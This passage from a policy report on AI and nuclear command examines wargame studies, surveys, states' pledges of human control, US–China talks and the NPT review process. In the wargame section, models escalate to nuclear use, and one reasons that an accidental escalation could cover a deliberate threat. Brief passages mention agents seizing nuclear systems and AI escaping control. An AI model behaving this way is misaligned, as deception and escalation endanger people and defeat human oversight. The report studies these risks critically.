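The example leaves out two complications. Real errors are not independent, because one cause, such as sunlight at a certain angle, can produce several false alarms in a night and then none for years. Officers also learn to ignore a system that often gives false alarms, which would eventually make the update less useful to D as well.

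Better software could also reduce both errors at once, as advocates of AI in early warning hope, and this would benefit both states. But from outside, C cannot tell whether D has improved its software or only made it more sensitive, and may well assume the worst. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop in Washington, where participants warned that states might believe their rivals had connected early warning directly to automated launch, and that such beliefs could cause escalation even if wrong.

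### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers fear bad advice more than faulty sensors, and have tested this danger by letting language models make decisions in invented crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an invented crisis between China and the United States, and that the way the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. These studies tested older models and mostly used single decisions or simplified rewards, so they could not show how a reputation builds over a long crisis.

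Payne (2026), of King's College London, tried to fill that gap in *AI Arms and Influence* by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

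At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, the crisis escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. The tournament had only three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. After one side took any nuclear step, from an alert upwards, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

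When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2, the most restrained model, seldom used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models, which had learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight against the others. A player that is more careful than its opponent to avoid nuclear war can be at a disadvantage, which is one reason a worried government may hesitate to show its worry.

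The accident rule also produced misunderstandings of the kind diplomats fear. Each nuclear step had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. The side that made the move knew this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, and some models then planned to exploit them. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accidental escalation could serve as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

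Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. No humans played the game for comparison. A bigger problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. The 95 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would advise a real leader to use nuclear weapons.

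Payne answers part of this criticism by noting that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions. This answer is fair but limited. It supports the more modest conclusion that a model's restraint in one test is weak evidence of restraint in another, and that two governments using different models could receive different advice about the same crisis.

These results are unlikely to alarm every government equally. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The Federation of American Scientists reports that it is unclear whether the United States is considering generative AI, which includes language models, for its nuclear forces. A commander with no such plans can think the study's warning applies only to others.

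### When fear is useful to one side

Some leaders might value the danger that others want to remove. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. The economist Thomas Schelling applied this reasoning to nuclear threats, and Schwartz and Horowitz apply it to AI. A leader who threatens to use nuclear weapons may be bluffing, because retaliation could destroy his own country, but fear of retaliation would not stop a machine that he has programmed to launch them.

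An experiment run through the polling company YouGov tested the idea on 117 British members of parliament in October 2024. Each MP answered questions about three versions of a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the first, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In the third, he added that an AI system would carry out the launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO action.

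| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat | Explicit and automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO acts | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to NATO action, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation hardly changed how likely the MPs thought nuclear use was, and the difference (first row, last two columns) is not statistically significant. But the MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support military action against an automated threat than against an explicit threat without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and preferred not to take the chance. The MPs may also have thought that a new and frightening weapon would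 make voters more willing to forgive a retreat.

The British public reacted differently to similar threats. In a sample of 800 people in 2023, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and the perceived chance of an accident by more than 13. The MPs saw no significant increase in the risk of accidents. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith that a government would test an automated system before switching it on.

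This is limited support for the steering-wheel theory, because the effects on MPs were modest, the scenario was hypothetical, and only one country took part. In a second public sample of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording about the computer's role, automation had no statistically significant effect on willingness to give in. The survey also measured how the targets of a threat say they would react, and did not test whether any leader would build the system. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited. In the public samples, explicit nuclear threats also increased support for military spending, which suggests a drawback.

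Even a limited incentive to use automation for coercion matters for negotiations. Warnings about accidents can persuade a government that wants to avoid them, but they may have less effect on one that hopes to coerce others, because its threats work partly by making the other side fear an accident.

### How different groups see the risks

The people around the negotiating governments worry about different things. The clearest ranking of the risks comes from the February 2025 workshop, whose 30 participants came from the American government, think tanks, universities and foundations. They saw little risk, and some benefit, in using AI for maintenance and for managing the forces. They considered its use in planning, targeting and decision support more dangerous, and thought the risk was highest when the stakes were high, there was little real data and humans had no time to check the result.

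The participants also counted early warning among the low-stakes uses, as long as it relied on older, rule-based software to combine data. This judgement is surprisingly mild, since Petrov's false alarm happened at this stage, and so would the missed attack that worries some Chinese experts. It may reflect confidence in the American system, which has several kinds of sensors and human checks. The participants were more worried about generative AI.

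The public evidence of what military and nuclear planners think is mostly testimony. Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that people who work on nuclear policy tended to ask why they should take up AI when they already had so many problems, including delayed and expensive weapons programmes, the growth of China's arsenal and Russian threats to Europe. Vaddi accepts that AI could introduce new kinds of failure, but thinks that better safety practices have made false alarms and accidents like those of the Cold War much less likely. He and McGuire are former civilian officials, however, and serving officers may think differently.

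Diplomats from states without nuclear weapons consider the whole path to a crisis, as well as who decides to launch. Their countries would suffer the effects of a nuclear war that they had no part in deciding. Su and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Austria and other states warned of "error and fast-tracked escalation". The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states that promotes nuclear disarmament, listed design flaws, biased data, deliberate misuse and AI's possible interaction with regional conflicts. It also warned that anti-satellite weapons could damage NC3.

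Disarmament groups share many of these concerns but draw more radical conclusions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI may distort the information leaders receive, leave them less time to decide and omit peaceful options from those it presents. Daryl Kimball, who wrote it, wants the nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. He thinks AI adds to the dangers of a system that was already unsustainable. A planner who thinks deterrence works could accept all the AI risks he lists and still reject his remedies.

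There is less evidence of how AI researchers see the danger. Some people at the Washington workshop feared that autonomous software agents could take over nuclear systems, and the group noted that hackers can quickly bypass the safeguards of AI models. Kimball cites a July 2026 warning by leading technologists that AI research may soon become automated and that people might then be unable to understand or control the results. This danger does not depend on whether any government puts AI into NC3, so a promise of human control over nuclear launches would do little to reassure people who fear it.

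*Emerging technology and nuclear security*, by Onderco and Zutt, reports a survey of 85 experts but does not compare these groups. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a large majority of the experts believed that technologies like AI made unintended nuclear escalation more likely. Onderco and Zutt were already presenting their research in October 2020, according to *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security* (2020), a notice from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna. So the experts answered before chatbots changed what most people mean by AI.

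None of these sources compares how planners, diplomats, AI researchers and disarmament groups rank the same list of risks, and none compares all nine nuclear-armed governments. The contrasts above come from what each group chose to discuss, and a diplomat who does not mention submarine tracking may still fear it. Automation bias is a concern in both the workshop report and Kimball's article, and Schwartz and Horowitz share it. That makes it a more promising first topic than "AI risk" in general, where each group could pursue a different problem.

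### Equal fear or enough fear

Governments have reached agreements without being equally afraid. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive because officials had to encode, transmit, decode and translate them. One important letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up their first hotline, a teleprinter link. Diplomats had discussed the idea before the crisis, but the governments acted on it only afterwards.

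The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Kennedy had feared Soviet missiles in Cuba, while Khrushchev had feared an American invasion of the island and resented American missiles in Turkey. But both men had been frightened enough to want a faster way to exchange messages. Payne thinks intense fear underlay how they handled the crisis. The hotline also required very little of either side, since neither had to give up a weapon, reveal a secret or accept the other's account of what had gone wrong.

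How worried governments must be before they accept an agreement depends on how much each would have to give up. If a measure helps both sides and neither gives up much, they can agree to it for different reasons. Limits on sensitive warning software or submarine tracking are harder to agree on, because one side may give up much more than the other. The less worried government would then have to become more worried or get something in return.

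The hotline is also a better precedent for dealing with false alarms than with missed attacks. If D's software reports an attack and its officers suspect an error, a quick call to C may help them, though they still have to decide whether to believe the answer. If the software has missed an attack, a hotline cannot help D's leaders, because they will not know to call and an attacker would not warn them. The same limit applies to newer proposals for hotlines on AI incidents.

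D would need a different kind of reassurance, such as a promise by C to keep its stealthiest missiles out of range, which D could at least partly check by watching bases and ships. In exchange, D could make its software less sensitive and require officers to confirm any warning with a second kind of sensor. C would then have less reason to fear a mistaken launch, and D less reason to fear a surprise attack. This exchange could work even if the two governments feared different things. But each would have to tell the other what it feared, and D's leaders may not want to admit that they think their missiles are easy to destroy.

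## What have the nuclear-armed states said and agreed with one another?

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted, in some form, that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons even if AI helps them. Russia has gone no further than remarks by one general. Israel and North Korea have said nothing on the question. None of these positions is part of a treaty, and no government has offered the others a way to check that it is keeping its word.

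The table compares each state's clearest position with the five steps between a warning and a launch: detection, assessment, options, authorisation and transmission.

| State | Commitment | Date | Status | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | October 2022 | Policy, with a narrower version in law since December 2024 | Authorisation and transmission; earlier steps if "critical" |
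| United Kingdom | Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | July 2022 | Policy, in a joint paper | The same |
| France | The same joint wording | July 2022 | Policy, in a joint paper | The same |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Leaders' understanding, in each side's own account of a meeting | Authorisation |
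| Russia | None; a commander indicated that people would keep the launch decision | December 2024 | One officer's remarks | Authorisation, at most |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | October 2026 | Statement at the UN | Authorisation |
| Pakistan | Almost the same wording as the British, French and American paper | September 2024 | Endorsement of a non-binding summit text | Authorisation and transmission; earlier steps if "critical" |
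| Israel | None | – | Silence | None |
| North Korea | None on AI; a law orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system | September 2022 | Silence on AI | None |

### Britain, France and the United States

These three allies made the broadest promise in July 2022, in a working paper on responsible practices submitted to that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised that people would stay involved in, and in control of, every action that is critical to "informing and executing" a state's decisions on using its nuclear weapons. This wording can apply to every step, but each government judges which actions are critical. They also called the commitment long-standing policy, so it described what they believed they already did and required them to give nothing up.

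Britain's own defence AI strategy, published in June 2022, is narrower. It promises human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times, however the armed forces use AI in strategic systems. That promise would be kept even if a prime minister ordered a nuclear strike after reading an AI assessment that no one had checked. France's clearest commitment is in the joint paper.

The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 changed the joint wording by using the phrase "in the loop" and by covering the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. A military planner might well want to automate the task of ending a nuclear exchange, because the president would have to reach surviving crews over damaged links.

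In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework that forbade the national security agencies to use AI to remove the human from these actions. That December, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's decision.

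American law therefore covers fewer steps than American policy. The statute covers the final steps, when the order is sent to the crews, but does not require a person to judge the warning. The broader promise to keep humans in the actions that inform the president is in a posture review and an internal framework, which a president can replace without asking Congress. A rival would have reason to trust that promise less than the statute.

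### China and Russia

China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. To reduce nuclear danger, China would prefer that all of the P5 promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It repeated that proposal in a 2025 white paper, according to *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), an analysis by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. Critics call the idea unenforceable and possibly counterproductive.

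States that promise not to use nuclear weapons first still need a rule about warning software. If a state plans to launch on warning and its software falsely detects an attack, its leaders can use nuclear weapons first while sincerely believing that they are retaliating.

Russia has made no comparable commitment. Its November 2024 nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but that rule would still allow him to rely on AI for all his information. The closest thing to a Russian position on AI is a December 2024 statement by Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles. He spoke of more automation in his force and indicated that people would keep the decision to launch.

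Karakaev's remarks are weak evidence of policy because he carries out nuclear orders and does not write doctrine, and no Russian leader has repeated the point as a promise to other states. In 2011 he also confirmed that Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand", was still in service. A Russian pledge of human control would raise the question of whether Perimeter complied with it, which may help to explain Russia's reluctance to make one, although Russia has not given this as a reason.

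### India and Pakistan

India stated its position on 19 October 2026 in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for the government, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". He endorsed the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", News India Times reported. The newspaper also described India as insisting on "human-in-the-loop" control, but that phrase does not appear in its quotations from Tewari. The difference matters because "in the loop" has a technical meaning, while Tewari's sentence applies only to the decision.

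In the same speech, India repeated older proposals that might reduce the risks from AI more than the new sentence would. Since 1998 it has sponsored a UN resolution calling for states to take nuclear weapons off high alert and stop aiming them at targets. If weapons took hours to prepare for launch, officers would have time to discover that a program had misread a radar. India also said it was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment.

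Pakistan's written commitment is broader than India's, which covers only the leader's decision. In September 2024, at an intergovernmental summit on military AI in Seoul, Pakistan endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the British, French and American wording almost exactly, including the words "informing and executing". The principle could therefore apply to Pakistan's warning centres. India did not endorse the text.

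The two governments may not run their forces any differently. Pakistan endorsed one passage in a long non-binding document and has not explained how it applies the passage to its own command system. Taken literally, the commitment is demanding, because a country that believes it may have less than a minute to identify an incoming missile would find it very hard to have a person check every action that informs its leaders. But Pakistan may consider few of those actions "critical", in which case India learns almost nothing from the endorsement.

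### Israel and North Korea

Israel has made no public statement about AI in nuclear decisions. Any promise about how it would use nuclear weapons would imply that it has them, which it refuses to confirm. It could still support a general principle that applies to all nuclear-armed states without naming them.

North Korea has not said anything about AI and human control of nuclear weapons, but its September 2022 law on nuclear forces could allow a strike without a human decision. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the weapons, and provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately". It does not mention AI or say whether "automatically" means that officers would follow orders given in advance or that a computer would launch the strike. The provision is meant to deter enemies from trying to kill Kim, and a promise that a human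 would always make the final decision could weaken that threat.

### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

The American and Chinese leaders took about a year to agree on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons. In November 2023, days before Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California, the South China Morning Post reported that the two would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. At the meeting they announced only that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. That month Paul Dean, then a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise that Britain, France and the United States had made.

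American and Chinese delegations discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, and the Americans asked China to be more open about its forces. China later suspended these consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to ECFR. The two countries' leaders still met in Lima on 16 November 2024, where they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

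China had not publicly accepted the principle before. Its acceptance was a diplomatic gain, because other governments can now quote China's own words when they ask what it does to keep control. The sentence also required little of either side, because neither government is known to have planned to let a machine decide on nuclear use.

Each government published its own account of the meeting, and they signed no agreement with definitions or a schedule for further talks. The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it, and it does not address AI-aided submarine hunts or drone strikes on radars. Biden left office nine weeks later, and an account of a conversation does not legally bind the next president.

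### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

Donald Trump's administration returned to the subject of AI through trade diplomacy. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during economic consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a communication channel for serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November.

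The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, a term researchers usually use for hypothetical systems that far surpass people. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. But Xinhua still used "AI" in reporting Xi's words in November. The name could affect what the channel covers, because an official might reasonably doubt that an error in an old missile-warning program was a "super intelligence incident".

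Berkowitz also notes that the announcement did not make clear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries were establishing the channel so that each could quickly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cited the official text of the speech, Bessent said each side would report incidents linked to its own models.

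The channel was therefore still being set up in the second week of November. Officials had discussed AI before the September summit, and Trump and Xi discussed it again on 19 November. It is unclear whether the new dialogue met by its November deadline.

Suppose the channel works and a Chinese warning system falsely reports an American missile. Chinese officers who suspect a software error might call Washington, but the channel seems to be meant for a different kind of emergency, such as an AI model that has escaped its developer's control and is attacking computers abroad. Calling would also mean admitting to a rival that their warning system might be faulty. American officials would face the same difficulty if their own system failed.

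Governments can also refuse to answer a hotline. China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A new channel would be more useful if the governments agreed in advance that certain events required an immediate answer, even during a political quarrel.

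### Talk of visits to nuclear sites

American and Chinese officials have also had informal, preliminary discussions about visiting each other's nuclear sites, according to an October 2026 CNN report carried by Scripps News. One of CNN's unnamed sources said that Chinese officials had first raised the idea with Americans that year. The discussions covered the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the source said Washington would also be open to discussing nuclear test sites. Working-level officials had mostly talked about nuclear matters on the sidelines of P5 meetings.

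Trump and Xi did not discuss the visits in September. Some former American officials suspected that China had suggested the visits to improve the mood before a summit. Dean, who has since left government for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, thought visits would be an extremely valuable confidence-building measure but advised the administration to negotiate with its "eyes wide open".

China has long resisted American requests for openness, partly because its arsenal is much smaller (about 600 warheads, compared with about 5,000 for the United States). If China let American officials into even one nuclear facility, the two governments would gain some experience in deciding what visitors may see and what must stay secret. They would need the same skills to exchange accounts of how officers check a computer's warning, although that exchange would be far more sensitive. A visit to a weapons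 laboratory would reveal almost nothing about warning software, and the report does not connect the proposal with AI.

### The Shenzhen declaration

In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin prepared for the first meeting of all three countries' leaders, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Beforehand, the South China Morning Post reported that their officials had been discussing a joint commitment to limit AI in nuclear arsenals, including rules to prevent automated decisions on nuclear use. Russia was more cautious than the others because formal restrictions on command systems could limit its military freedom, according to *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* (2026), a summary of the report by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg.

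The governments also disagreed about the format of the summit. On 11 November, eight days before the meeting, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing wanted each leader to read a prepared statement, while Washington wanted a freer discussion.

Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the declaration of 19 November. Its four points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command.

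That dialogue could include AI, but the declaration does not require it to. It also sets no date for a first meeting and does not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the three countries would stay in contact at working level, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

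Trump and Xi also discussed AI in a separate meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both remarks. The first version would apply to a drone choosing one truck to attack, but the second might not, because it covers only major operations.

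Xinhua gave a more general account than Bessent, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This account describes a proposal by Xi and does not mention an agreement on military decisions. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but a government could not hold China to Bessent's version by quoting Xinhua's.

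Bessent's version covers more kinds of weapon than the Lima statement but requires less human control. It extends to conventional operations, which matters because AI-guided conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces. But a person can be "involved" without controlling anything. For example, an officer who switches on a system and later reads its report has been involved in the attacks it carried out. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in these remarks. The agreement would apply to nuclear use, since that is a major military operation, but Lima's "human control over the decision" remains the stronger standard for that case.

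Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also develop "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

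Nobody has published an account of why the three-way declaration left out AI. Russia's caution is one plausible explanation. China and the United States had less reason to leave AI out, because they had accepted human control in Lima two years earlier and, according to Bessent, agreed on a related principle in Shenzhen. But the newspaper may also have overstated how far the discussions had gone, as it did before the California summit in 2023.

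### Speed and coverage

Talks between two leaders can be fast. The United States announced the September dialogue and incident channel within a week of the preparatory talks, and officials put together the agenda for Shenzhen within weeks. A small group can also adapt an agreement to its own weapons. China and the United States could exchange information about their early-warning procedures without having to give it to India or North Korea.

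The commitments made so far at this speed need more work before they can change anything. When the leaders agreed on the channel and on human involvement, their governments had yet to explain what the channel was for or what the human would do. If Russia was the reason AI was absent from the declaration, even one extra participant may have made agreement harder.

ECFR suggests that the three powers start with a more promising task, advance notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with both China and the United States, but those two have none with each other. China has refused to commit to a new agreement, but voluntarily gave the United States notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. ECFR also proposes that China set up a centre like the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which are staffed around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the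 American and Russian centres helped to reassure Moscow that American defensive measures were not aimed at Russia.

Although ECFR does not mention AI, both measures would reduce the danger from faulty warning software. If Chinese officers know that the United States will test a missile at noon, they can check the computer's report against information that did not come from its sensors. Advance notice works whether the software is old or new, and neither side has to reveal its code. Britain and France could join easily, since they already announce their launches voluntarily under an international code of conduct.

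China, Russia and the United States have about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, so a war among them could do by far the most damage. But the nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs. A Chinese–American agreement covers one pair, an agreement among China, Russia and the United States covers three, and one among the P5 covers ten. Each of the other 26 pairs includes at least one of the four states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The states in most of those pairs are unlikely ever to fight each other, but India and Pakistan did in May 2025.

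None of the agreements of 2024 and 2026 would have applied to that fighting, because India and Pakistan are not parties to the Lima statement, the incident channel or the Shenzhen declaration. A call from Washington or Beijing might help calm a crisis over several days, but it could not help Pakistani officers determine within 45 seconds whether a BrahMos was carrying a nuclear warhead.

India and Pakistan's bilateral agreements have had mixed results. Every January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of the nuclear installations they promise not to attack. A 2005 agreement requires them to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but it does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. If Pakistani software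 had classified the missile as the start of an attack, officers would have had no notice from India to help them correct the error.

It might still make sense for the largest powers to go first. China builds its nuclear forces partly with the United States in mind, while India pays attention to China's forces and Pakistan to India's. If China became less worried about an American surprise attack and kept more of its weapons off alert, India might feel safer, and in turn Pakistan might too. That would require each government to notice its rival's restraint and respond to it, and it would take years. It would also leave unresolved the dispute over Kashmir, which India and Pakistan have repeatedly fought over.

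The larger powers might also offer their rules to others after testing them. Other states have adopted versions of the Russian–American practice of giving notice of launches. But India wants a "universal, non-discriminatory" approach to nuclear disarmament, and it has refused for more than half a century to join a treaty that gives five states a special status. It may object to a rule on AI that three of those states wrote without India, even if it agrees with the content.

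The Trump administration has shown little interest in widening the talks on AI. On the day of the Shenzhen declaration, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The next day he described the planned guardrails as something he and Xi would do, "the two of us".

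## What can the Non-Proliferation Treaty review cycle do, and where does it stop?

The review cycle of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) brings together five of the nine nuclear-armed states, more than a summit between two or three leaders can, and almost every country without nuclear weapons. The treaty has 190 or 191 parties, depending on whether one counts North Korea. In the cycle that ended in May 2026, many of them wanted the five to promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. One draft of the conference's final document called for such control, but the next draft dropped this language. The conference then failed, mainly because of a dispute over Iran.

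### How a review works

The treaty's parties hold a conference every five years to review how they are carrying it out. A Preparatory Committee meets in each of the three years before the conference, and can meet again in the conference year (Sanaa Alvira, *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, 2025). At these meetings, governments make speeches and submit working papers, which are proposals from one state or a group of states and do not commit any others. The committee is supposed to send recommendations to the conference, but in May 2025 it could not agree on any. It settled little more than the dates, venue and president of the 2026 conference.

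The conference lasts four weeks. After a general debate, delegates divide into three main committees. Main Committee I, whose remit includes disarmament and international security, would handle most discussion of nuclear uses of AI, according to the division of work reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). The president meanwhile drafts a final document, which the conference customarily adopts by consensus, so a single party can block it.

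A final document does not amend the treaty, and the parties disagree about how far it binds them, as Williams points out in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* (2024). But it can be specific. In 2000 the parties agreed on steps that included a moratorium on nuclear tests, and in 2010 they agreed on a plan with 64 actions. If they agreed on a sentence about AI, any party could quote it when asking the five nuclear-weapon states what they had done.

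No conference since 2010 has produced an agreed document. The second conference, in 1980, also ended without one, but the parties had never failed twice in a row before 2022. In 2026 they failed for a third consecutive time.

### AI in the cycle before 2026

The 2022 draft final document used the word "technology" 27 times, but Williams found only one mention that concerned how emerging technologies affect nuclear risks or disarmament. In that sentence, the five nuclear-weapon states would have promised to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities" from disruptive technologies and cyber capabilities, and to refrain from related actions that could increase nuclear risks. The sentence did not name AI, and it left each state to judge which of its own actions were risky.

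Another paragraph of the draft would have committed the five to more regular dialogue, with each other and with non-nuclear states, about what emerging technologies might mean. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network in 2023, reports that no party objected to it. But Russia blocked the whole document, so the paragraph was not adopted. Dawn (2026) attributes this mainly to the document's references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces occupied.

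Saltini wanted the parties to build on that paragraph. She proposed that all nine nuclear-armed states stop adding neural networks (software that learns from data) to critical parts of their command systems until researchers could explain how the networks reached their results. The five could begin discussing this at preparatory meetings. She cited the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests as a precedent. It gave Washington time to develop other ways of checking its weapons and made a test ban easier to support. The comparison is weak in one respect, because foreign instruments can often detect a nuclear explosion but not a change in software.

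Lindsay Rand of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued in 2024 that diplomats should hesitate to raise AI in official multilateral talks. She feared doing so could undermine what agreement there was on reducing nuclear risks. Alvira quotes this warning and takes it seriously, but thinks a treaty that ignored AI would no longer reflect the technology that shapes nuclear dangers.

In April 2025 the Stockholm Initiative, the group of non-nuclear states that had warned of design flaws and biased data, submitted a working paper on emerging technologies. Alvira calls it the first NPT document dedicated to their effects. The group asked for more awareness, dialogue and transparency, and considered how the same technologies could help verify disarmament. The copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs refers to the call for dialogue made at the 2022 conference. Governments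 can therefore still use an unadopted text to return to a subject.

At the preparatory meeting that followed, the African Group said states must maintain "full and meaningful human control" over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems until these were eliminated. Brazil warned that putting AI into command systems could lead states to expand and improve their arsenals. South Korea wanted the five to endorse the 2024 Seoul summit's wording, which covers actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

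China objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" in the committee's draft recommendations, saying it was poorly defined and had no internationally agreed definition. The objection was reasonable, since governments and experts use the phrase differently. The chair's revision dropped "meaningful" instead of defining the phrase, and asked the five nuclear-weapon states to reaffirm human control over *decisions to use* the weapons, which is a narrower commitment.

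### The drafts of 2026

Delegates had many chances to learn about the subject. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, covered AI and the treaty in a February briefing, *The nuclear–AI nexus* (2026). During the conference, Austria, Mexico and Indonesia hosted an event on moving beyond "human in the loop", and Germany co-organised one on how AI might reduce nuclear risks, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute. Such events run alongside the negotiations and produce no agreed text.

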